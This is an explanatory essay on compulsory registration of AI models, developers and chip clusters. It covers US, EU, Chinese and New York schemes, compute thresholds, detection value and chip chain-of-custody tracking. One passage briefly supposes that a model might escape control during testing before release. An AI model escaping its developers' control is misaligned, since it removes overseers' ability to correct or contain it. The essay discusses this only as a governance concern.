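# Whether compulsory registration of AI models and computing power can be justified before it is shown to detect anything

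## What registration requires and what detection value means

Compulsory registration of AI is a legal duty to tell a public authority that one has, makes or runs a specified thing, such as a powerful AI model or a large group of the chips used to train such models. The authority records the information in a registry, which it may publish or keep confidential, but does not have to approve anything. China has had such duties since 2022. The US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025, the European Union's has applied since August 2025, and New York State's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some researchers would also register the chips themselves.

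Supporters expect registries to show governments what the industry is building and to deter people from working in secret. They also want traceability, so that investigators can link an incident to the model, the hardware and the legal person responsible. Very little published evidence bears on whether a registry finds anyone who wants to stay hidden, so it is an open question whether a state may impose the duty before learning what it achieves. The answer depends a good deal on what the duty is and what counts as detection.

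### Registration and its neighbours

Registration requires filing information with an authority, as parents do when they register a birth. The authority can't refuse, and the activity goes ahead once the paperwork is in. Licensing, which a pharmacist needs, forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Under public disclosure, a company publishes information for anyone to read, and no authority needs to hold a list. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company's account of itself is true. Registration includes no such check, so the authority has only the filer's word unless somebody investigates.

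Actual statutes mix these requirements. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) requires registration, although its central clause reads like a licence. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" on file. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models; the Act defines them by the amount of computing used to train them.) No official approves or rejects the statement, so a company that files it and pays its share of the supervising office's costs may carry on. The Act also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which is disclosure. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027, requires independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers, a news site for the payments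 industry.

A law can require the registration of developers, models or hardware. Registering developers gives the authority a name, an address and a contact. Registering models gives it a record of each one, perhaps with a date, the amount of computing used and some test results. One developer may have many models, including some that it never releases. Registering hardware means listing chips, or clusters, which are groups of chips linked so that they can work on one task. A cluster is housed in a building, exists before any model is trained on it, and may belong to a cloud company that trains no models itself.

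The choice of what to register determines what counts as a gap in the registry. If a well-known company secretly trains an extra model, a registry of models has a gap, but a registry of developers does not, since the company is already on it. A registry of clusters may not have a gap either, if the company used machines it had declared, though an official could at least ask what those machines were doing that month.

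### Training compute and thresholds

The American and European schemes decide who must file mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. A threshold is the amount above which the duty to file applies. Some laws also use hardware or revenue thresholds.

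The American order of 2023 set its model threshold at 10^26 operations and its cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. At a third of that speed, it would need about five weeks.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives mostly practical reasons for counting operations, even though people worry about what a model can do. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, others can verify the figure afterwards, and runs on this scale cost so much that a threshold does not affect small companies and university groups. The article recommends using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because compute is only loosely related to danger, partly because algorithms improve. It cites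 an estimate that every nine months, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a 10^26 model with roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

Nobody would have to register that model, so its absence from the list would not be a violation. Coverage is the share of models, chips or clusters subject to registration that are actually registered. It measures compliance with the threshold, which may be in the wrong place, so coverage could be 100% while the registry listed a shrinking part of what its supporters care about.

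There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU AI Act also counts other work that enhances the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would therefore exceed New York's threshold of 10^26, but it would fall below that threshold if only pre-training were counted, as is usual.

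### The United States, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) covered both models and hardware. Companies developing the most powerful models, or showing an intent to, had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

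The model threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, and the department began with a mandatory survey. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau conducts its industrial surveys under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about the supply of goods for national defence. According to the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the Act's maximum penalty is a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford such a training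 run, but the prison term may matter to whoever signs the form.

Commerce then tried to make the survey routine. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that companies report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer, and all of it would stay confidential. A company that was no longer covered would still have to file seven quarterly statements that nothing had changed.

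This never became binding. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and in July 2026 the relevant part of the regulations in the eCFR still ended at section 702.6, without the section 702.7 that Commerce had reserved for the AI reports. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Which models qualify depends on their cyberattack and defence capabilities, which officials are to measure with classified tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary and short of formal licensing, and notes that it may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Because developers can decline without breaking any rule, the scheme is not registration.

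### The European Union and China

In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model that meets the test for "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, a tenth of the American figure. The two weeks start when the model meets the test or the provider learns that it will, so notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Fines under Article 101 go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission's power to impose them began in August 2026.

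China has no compute threshold. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must file within ten working days of starting the service, giving the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend the filing duty to generative services with the same kind of public influence and add a security assessment. In practice, officials examine a generative service before they list it, and the provider waits for the listing before offering it to the public. The generative AI scheme therefore works much more like a licence, although the Chinese word is usually translated as "filing" or "registration". It also leaves out models that are not offered to the public, so a laboratory that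 trained a very powerful system for its own use would not have to file under these measures, however much compute it used.

### New York

The RAISE Act requires only "large frontier developers" to register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The legal site Mondaq reports that the amendment introduced the current compute and revenue tests. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

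Developers have to disclose little when they register. The version of the statute in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, checked in June 2026, lists the developer's identity and trading names, its principal address and New York offices, its main owners and three contacts. A private company's main owners are those who hold 5% or more, or did in the last five years; for a public company the threshold is 50%. The list does not include the developer's models, their compute or the clusters behind them, though the office may ask for more information. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts materially change. The office publishes the names of developers that have filed.

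All frontier developers, large or not, must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must send summaries to the office, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, the National Law Review reports.

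The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the smallest revenue that brings a company under the duty. The larger penalties that press accounts usually give, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, are for large developers that fail to publish or transmit a required document, make misleading statements, fail to report an incident, or depart from their own safety framework. A missing registration is arguably also a missing "required document", in which case the larger penalties could apply too, since the daily penalty comes on top of any other. The state hasn't settled the point. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters how it would act against companies that do not register, The Paypers reports.

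### Detection value

What would it take for one of these registries to detect something? The useful quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

detection value = P(found with the registry) − P(found without it)

Both terms refer to the same violation and to the same enforcement budget.

Suppose ten companies each carry out a training run above the threshold. Eight announce their runs, so an authority with no registry learns of those eight from the news. The state then introduces a registry. A ninth company, which obeys the law but saw no reason for a press release, files. The tenth keeps its run hidden and does not file. The registry has raised the chance that the authority knows about a run picked at random from the ten from 0.8 to 0.9, but the chance that it knows about the hidden run remains zero.

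Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The gain of 0.1 is an improvement in how well the authority can see the industry, which may be worth paying for. If the worry is concealment, the detection value is zero, even though coverage has reached 90%.

The condition about the same violation matters because registration creates a new offence, the failure to register. An authority that fines five companies for this offence can credit the registry with finding five violations, even if it already knew about all five training runs and so detected nothing new.

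The budget matters because running a registry takes staff time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten investigators with no registry would find a certain hidden run with probability 0.20. With a registry, three of them process filings. The other seven waste less time on runs that the registry already explains, and they find the hidden run with probability 0.18. The detection value is then −0.02. If the state instead hires three extra clerks to process the filings, the fair comparison is with thirteen investigators and no registry. I see no general reason to expect a negative value, but it is possible.

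### Why a list needs a second source

A registry lists only those who registered, so it cannot by itself reveal undeclared activity, meaning work that should be on the registry and isn't. Finding that work requires comparing the registry with a source that does not depend on the developer's honesty, such as a chip seller's records, a cloud company's bills, a data centre's electricity use, or an employee who reports the work.

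A little algebra shows what the list contributes. Let q be the chance that a second source picks up some trace of a hidden run. Let r₁ be the chance that an authority with a registry, faced with that trace, recognises it as undeclared work, and r₀ the same chance for an authority without one. If the registry leaves q unchanged, then

detection value = q × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose q, the chance that a second source produces a trace of a secret run, is 0.3. Without a list, a large data centre with an unexplained load is one of many, and investigators recognise its significance one time in five. With a list, they can check who has declared what, and they recognise it seven times in ten. The detection value is 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 0.15. If there is no second source, q is zero and so is the detection value, however complete the list. The detection value is also zero if investigators would have recognised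 the trace just as often without the list, as they might when an employee tells them the run was secret.

Executive Order 14110 would have let officials begin to compare reports from separate sources. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it even if the owner trained no models, so when a developer rented its machines, both companies would have had to report. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines for large training runs. Those reports would have been a fully separate source, because the providers would have been reporting on their customers rather than on themselves. The January 2024 survey went to companies that the bureau had already identified, so it could give officials detailed information about those companies but could not uncover unknown ones.

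In Europe, the Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified it about, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to such models. In New York, members of the public may report safety incidents, although the office is only required to review reports from developers. The published list of registrants also lets a rival or a journalist notice a missing name.

New York's registry probably has close to no value for detecting that a developer exists, because of who has to register. It covers companies with a frontier model and over $500 million in revenue, which are about the hardest developers to overlook, and the press was naming OpenAI and Anthropic as registrants before the deadline. A developer with rich backers and few sales, which an official might plausibly not have heard of, does not have to register. Any larger benefit would have to come from the ownership details,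 contacts and reporting duties that accompany the registry.

### Unproven and shown to be absent

"There is no evidence that registries detect hidden work" can mean that nobody has tested whether they do, or that a proper test found no effect. If nobody has tested it, the detection value is unproven and might be large, whereas a proper test that found no effect would show that the value is absent or too small for the test to detect.

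An empty record is not enough to tell the two apart. Suppose an authority runs a registry for a year and catches no one. There may have been no violators, the fear of punishment may have deterred them, or the authority may have missed them. If there were two hidden runs and the authority had a 30% chance of finding each, it would still find neither about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). With twenty hidden runs and the same chance of finding each, it would find none less than once in a thousand times, so a blank year would be strong evidence that the true chance was much lower. But the authority does not know whether there were two hidden runs, twenty or none, and it needs the second source again to find out.

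New York's registry is still unproven because the Act is not yet in force. From 2028, the office must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed. The Act does not require it to count developers who failed to register.

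## The case for registering models so that governments can see them

The best-developed defence of model registration is that governments should know what known AI companies are building. They could learn this from a registry even if it never uncovered a hidden training run. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made the original proposal. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote, turned it into a detailed design. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning.

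### What governments cannot see

Hadfield takes the word "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who used it for the records a state depends on. Officials could tax land once they had a map of who held which plot, and could keep track of people once everyone had a fixed surname. AI was legible enough until about 2022. A program that scored loan applications or distinguished malignant tumours from benign ones did one task, and the authorities already knew the bank or hospital that used it.

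General-purpose models are harder for governments to observe. They have no fixed list of uses, and nobody can yet predict what a larger one will do. The people who know most about them work under confidentiality agreements at a few companies. Outsiders can learn about most other technologies without relying on what companies volunteer. A safety agency can buy a car and crash it, and an inventor who wants a patent has to publish how the invention works. But researchers outside the leading AI companies can't afford to rebuild a frontier model, and querying one through its public interface reveals little about how the company trained it. Officials therefore know mostly what developers have chosen to tell them.

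This leaves a legislator badly placed to judge whether the models are dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI may threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, finds the idea ridiculous. Hadfield thinks governments can set up a registry before they pick a side, because she expects the filings to help settle the dispute. This is the strongest part of her case, because a government that had to prove models were dangerous before asking about them could never ask if the proof was in the companies' files. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument and lists model registration among fifteen policy goals that would produce evidence. The argument leaves open whether the wish to learn can by itself justify a legal duty.

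The proposal also depends on filing being easy. Developers would mostly report facts they already have, and they wouldn't need to pass a test or meet a standard. Hadfield says the paperwork would even help companies, because it would make them keep track of what they are building. She acknowledges that governments must weigh the burden against the benefits, and cites Neel Guha and colleagues, who examined whether such schemes are feasible.

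### Where the threshold goes

In 2023 Hadfield and her co-authors wanted the registration threshold set slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and they expected it to move. Hadfield explains that they based it on the limit of the government's knowledge, not on an estimate of where danger begins. Officials were unfamiliar with anything beyond GPT-4, whether or not it was risky.

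McKernon and colleagues have the more conventional aim of listing every model that might cause significant harm or disruption. In their example, a model qualifies if it passes any one of several thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 10^12 parameters (also called weights) active while it runs. For models aimed at high-risk fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make such work easier, 10^23 operations is enough. They chose figures that would leave out every model released before 2024.

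Over time, these two reasons justify moving the threshold in opposite directions. A threshold set at the limit of officials' knowledge can rise once they have read two years of filings on models of a certain size. But it has to fall if it is meant to mark danger, because better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Anyone worried about danger will object if the registry leaves out these smaller but equally able models. Hadfield can worry less about the omission, since officials will already have studied models with similar abilities. But this assumes that what officials learned from the earlier models applies to the new ones, and a small model built by a new method could surprise them as much as a large one.

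Hadfield appears to be out of date in saying that models with openly published weights fall below the registration threshold because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues listed Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights Meta released, as the model trained on the most data.

### What a developer would file

Suppose a company is about to release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the 2024 design, the company must register before any member of the public can use the model, either directly or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

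The company gives its legal name, address and emergency contacts. It reports the number of parameters and the training compute to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. The compute figure includes fine-tuning and other later training. The company says which types of data it used, such as text, images or genetic sequences, but not where the data came from. It describes the model's architecture in enough detail for an expert to distinguish it from similar models, but not enough for a rival to copy it. It also describes its security measures, the model's intended uses and its plans for monitoring the model after release. It submits the results of any tests it has run, but the registry doesn't require it to run tests or to hand over the weights or training data.

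McKernon and colleagues ask for little information about hardware. The developer would state the total computing power of its clusters and name any cloud provider, but would not give locations, which a saboteur could use. The provider's name may be useful because officials with the power to question that provider could check the developer's figures. They could do this only for declared runs, however, since they would not know which provider to question about an undeclared one.

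McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier. Drug companies must register a new drug before clinical trials begin, and the paper concedes that an AI model could also do harm before release, for instance if someone stole its weights or it escaped control during testing. They chose the later date because the information is more reliable by then and because many experimental models never reach the public.

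Registering only released models fits poorly with the argument for legibility. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own staff, officials would learn nothing about it from a registry of released models. By Hadfield's reasoning, this is the model they most need to know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes that developers register frontier systems whether or not they release them. This fits the argument better, although companies would have to register more models.

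After registering, the company reviews its entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would put constant pressure on developers and add little. A new version of a registered model needs a complete new entry only if it exceeds the most capable earlier version by about 20% in size, compute, training data or certain dangerous abilities, or if it comes out more than two years after the original. Otherwise the company only reports the new version's name. Read literally, the 20% rule would let a company double the original training compute over five successive versions, each using 15% more than the one before (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01), without triggering a complete new entry. The twice-yearly review would have to catch the increase.

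Only approved government staff would read the filings. The public could look up only whether a particular model was registered. The paper warns of leaks, citing the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. It also recommends that civil servants run the registry themselves, with little outsourcing, partly so that the government builds up its own expertise.

### How buyers would enforce the duty

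McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for failing to register, but they expect most of the pressure to come from customers. It would be illegal for a business to use a model that should be registered but isn't. Before building a frontier model into its product, a company would have to look up the model's identifier in a public database or face a fine. Employers and banks already make similar checks, on whether a new recruit may work in the country and on who their customers are.

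If customers can be fined for buying from unregistered developers, those developers lose sales, and the authority doesn't need an inspector for every transaction. The rule also affects foreign developers. A company with no office or assets in the country might ignore a fine, but it has to register if it wants to sell to customers there, because the authority can enforce fines against them.

Hadfield adds that the same check could work as an off-switch. If one developer's filing disclosed a dangerous ability that its competitors hadn't tested for, the authority could suspend the registration of the competitors' models, and businesses using them would have to stop. How quickly they stopped would depend on how often they checked. A hospital might go on using a suspended model for months if it checked only when it signed an annual contract, but it could cut the model off within seconds if its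 software checked with every request, an option Hadfield suggests.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. A buyer who finds no entry for a model must rely on the developer's own figures for compute and data to tell whether the model is unlawful or just too small to qualify. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee the model's status in their contracts. An honest buyer could then sue if the guarantee proved false, but would still be taking the developer's word for the facts that the registry exists to record. The check also confirms only that an entry exists, so it would not catch a false one.

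If a model's weights are openly published, a company can download the model and run it on its own machines without sending requests through the developer. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should cover such use. A model used only inside its developer's laboratory has no buyers to do the checking.

A power to suspend models also brings the scheme close to licensing. The developer doesn't need permission to start, so the filing is still registration. But if officials can suspend a model because they think it dangerous, the developer needs their continued consent to keep selling it. The 2023 proposal mentioned removal from the registry only as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings, and McKernon and colleagues say that a registry should not include licensing. The power to suspend that Hadfield describes is wider. A government that took it would need to decide what counts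 as dangerous enough, a question the registry was supposed to help it study first.

### Which of the aims depend on finding undeclared models

The 2024 report gives four aims for a registry: monitoring the technology, enforcing rules, designing new ones and building public expertise. Some of these aims depend much more than others on finding undeclared models.

Civil servants who read filings, question developers and compare test results will gain expertise from the models on a registry, however incomplete it is. They need time and technical training to do this, and the government will learn nothing from a registry that nobody with such training reads.

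Monitoring depends a little on every developer registering. If nine of ten frontier developers file, officials can still follow most trends in compute, data and reported abilities. But if the missing developer is well ahead of the others, the registry will omit the country's best model, and officials will underestimate the most advanced abilities. A handful of smaller undeclared models would matter much less.

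Missing filings can affect new regulation more than it first appears. A legislature could use the registry to see how many models a proposed rule would cover, or to write a rule for models with a particular ability, without finding anyone who had failed to file. But suppose the filings show that every registered developer protects its weights well, and the legislature concludes that it needs no security rule. If the developers who didn't file are the careless ones, that conclusion is wrong. Officials can avoid this mistake without finding every missing model, but they need some idea of how the missing models differ from the registered ones.

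A registry can help with some enforcement without detecting anything. Once a model and its developer are on record, an authority can see which rules apply to them, demand a safety test or serve legal papers on the right company. McKernon and colleagues also hope that a registry will help officials identify violations of existing laws, such as those on biological weapons and export controls. But a developer that is breaking those laws has an obvious reason not to file, or to file something uninformative. Identifying violations therefore requires detection, and the case from legibility can't justify a registry for that purpose.

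### Whether registration exposes bad actors

Hadfield and colleagues went further in 2023, writing that registration would bring an immediate benefit by separating scrupulous developers from those with troubling motives. They argued that most developers who comply will mean no harm, so the requirement can help reveal those who want to evade it, and law enforcement can look at them more closely.

The claim that registration lets governments see models is a claim about detection. It would be right if officials could tell from a registry who hadn't filed, but a registry lists only those who have.

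A hypothetical example shows how the sorting could succeed or fail. Fifty developers ought to register, and five of them have something to hide. Forty of the other forty-five file, and five don't because they misread the threshold or missed the deadline. Three of the five with something to hide also file, since the form is confidential and nobody verifies it, and two stay away. Two of the seven developers who didn't file therefore have something to hide. That is 29%, compared with 10% of all fifty, so failing to file is evidence against a developer.

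But officials can act on that evidence only if they know the missing developers exist. Suppose they have heard of the five harmless ones from the news but not of the other two, who are keeping quiet. Then they will suspect only developers who were confused or late. Three of the five developers with something to hide are on the registry and look respectable.

Real failures to report can be just as hard to interpret, because a company that stays silent may be concealing something or may read the law differently. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026 to the EU's AI Office, and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The reporting duty covers incidents, not registration, but an official would have the same difficulty interpreting a failure to register.

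So the claim needs evidence that officials find some of the developers who don't file, and that these developers are worse than the ones who do. The 2023 essay offers none, and existing schemes don't seem able to supply it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing scheme has an independent technical means of verifying that developers have disclosed the relevant training runs. Hadfield and colleagues nearly concede the point when they write that a registry would give officials a view of "(at least good faith)" developments around the world.

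Part of the claim holds because buyers can check whether a model is registered. A developer selling a large model has to reveal itself to customers, and each of them has a reason to notice if the model isn't registered. Customers therefore provide the kind of second source that a registry needs to detect anything. They would be good at exposing a seller who hadn't registered, but they would not expose a group that trained a model for its own use, which is the more worrying case.

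### What officials could learn without a registry

Another objection to the case from legibility is that governments can learn about AI in other ways. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting and audits as ways to get the same knowledge, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds whistleblower protection. Officials also read what companies publish and talk to company staff. A registry should be credited only with what officials learn from it and would not have learned otherwise.

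A registry could give governments information that companies don't make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their leading models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the two scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers had changed many of their criteria and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and both would be on Hadfield's form. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5.

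The 2024 round of the same index supports the objection. Several companies revealed their training compute for the first time when the researchers asked them to submit reports, though no law required it. But the disclosures didn't last. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025, although it was one of the highest scorers. Since a request can evidently produce the information, a legal duty would help mainly by making companies report it again the next year.

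Voluntary testing is a more serious alternative to registration. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then the centre had completed more than forty assessments, some on unreleased systems. Officials who can test a model learn things about its abilities that its developer might leave off a form or might not know. A registry would therefore add little about what these five companies' models can do. It could still add the compute and data figures, and it would cover companies outside the arrangement, such as Meta.

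The voluntary arrangement is less secure than it sounds. In May the centre had no permanent basis in law. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. The framework also gives the government no power to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes, whereas Hadfield's scheme would let it suspend a model.

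A fair comparison would give both the registry and the testing centre a basis in statute, since Congress could legislate for either. Being compulsory did not protect the American reporting duty of 2023, which disappeared when a new president rescinded the order behind it. Even compared with a statutory testing centre, a registry would still require every company above the threshold to answer the same questions, with penalties for false answers, and to disclose figures on compute and data that companies have shown they prefer to keep private.

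Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration scheme specifically for AI. New York has since opened one, but it records owners and contacts rather than models, so it offers much less than she proposed. The RAISE Act's regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally are closer to what she wants officials to see, but the state could require those without keeping a registry.

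## The case for registering chips and clusters to deter and trace violations

A laboratory that trains a model only for its own staff has no customers who might notice that the model isn't registered, but it still has to buy chips from someone. If the state knows who holds the chips that frontier training needs, a developer would struggle to gather enough of them for a secret run without leaving a gap in someone's records. Hadfield's case for registering models could hold even if the registry never found anyone, but the case for registering hardware couldn't, because its supporters promise that it will make hidden training harder.

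### Why chips are easier to follow than models

Chips can't be copied, unlike a model's weights, which anyone with access can copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes computing power as detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of electricity, and excludable, because governments can stop people from buying chips. It is also quantifiable, since a rule can refer to a number of operations. Data, algorithms and finished models are poorer targets for regulation.

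The supply of AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive item watched by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls among nuclear suppliers, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. State-of-the-art AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry could ignore phones and ordinary computers.

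In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards and rely much less on searching for secret data centres, because missing chips are harder to detect than enriched uranium. Uranium gives off radiation, whereas a stolen AI chip looks from a distance like any other computer equipment. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips, and satellite photographs are unlikely to show which ones do.

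Searching works better for very large sites. Scher and Thiergart think it may be effective for sites with more than about 50,000 chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, says that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it takes up too much land and power. If that is right, a registry would add little to what officials could find out about the biggest sites. Its value for detection would come mostly from smaller clusters that still matter but could be overlooked.

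### How a chip registry would work

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out the original design. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep records explaining how those weights were produced. An authority would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. Later proposals have added detail on monitoring the supply, which is the part of the design that would use a registry.

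Registration starts at the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could visit all of them. The manufacturer gives each of the 10,000 chips a unique identifier and logs it. Inspectors compare the log with the plant's capacity, because a batch left out of the log would also be missing from every later record.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a batch of chips to a company that builds servers, which sells it on to a cloud provider. Each seller reports the transfer and each buyer confirms it. The reports form a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If some chips disappear on the way to the cloud provider, the server company is the last recorded holder and has to account for them. This gives it a reason to check its buyers before it sells. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be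 enough to start with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The cloud provider then declares its clusters. It reports 9,500 chips in one building and gives the address.

Registry staff now compare the records. The factory logged 10,000 chips, and the sales reports show that all of them reached the provider, which has declared 9,500. Customs data may show whether the other 500 left the country. They could be spares in a warehouse or running in an undeclared building. Either way, officials can ask the provider where those 500 chips are, and it must answer. Finally, inspectors visit declared sites and check the identifiers of a sample of chips against the registry.

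Officials can look for undeclared clusters by checking which reported chip sales don't match a declared site, a comparison that a registry of models doesn't allow. A cluster registry needs sales reports as a second source because a buyer who wants to stay hidden won't declare a cluster. The seller usually has no reason to hide the sale and has already reported it. The comparison fails when buyer and seller both want to hide the sale, as in chip smuggling.

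A registry also misses chips sold before it began. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Suppose there are 5 million untracked chips when a registry opens, the total stock doubles every year, and the registry records every new chip. After three years only one chip in eight is untracked, but there are still 5 million of them, minus those that have broken, and someone planning a secret run cares about how many chips are available, not their share of the total. The age of the untracked chips limits their usefulness more than their shrinking share does, since old chips are slow and use a lot of power for the work they do.

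None of these steps needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of ownership and location as highly feasible within a year, but they assume a worldwide response as determined as America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They were writing about a treaty between rival states, each of which might spend billions on cheating. A government that registers only the chips on its own territory faces weaker opponents and can send inspectors without asking another country, but it can't track chips that go abroad.

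### How small a cluster should count

The proposals differ widely in how much hardware someone may hold before having to declare it. The American order set its threshold for a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that took about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion operations per second at the precision often used for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of the compute supply, and gives as example thresholds the same 10^20 for a cluster and 10^25 total operations for a training run. The registry is part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training runs above a chosen size.

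*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, sets a far lower threshold. It covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. That computing capacity is about 1/6,300 of the American threshold.

The gap exists because the two rules had different purposes. The American order required reports on the largest clusters and banned nothing. Scher and colleagues would ban initial training runs above 10^24 operations and later training above 10^23, and would monitor smaller runs from 10^22 upwards. Sixteen H100s running at their theoretical maximum would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unregistered cluster of that size couldn't complete a banned initial run by itself in any useful time. The drawback is a much longer registry. Sixteen chips fit into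 two eight-chip servers, so many universities and small companies would have to file, and officials would have to sort out their mistakes.

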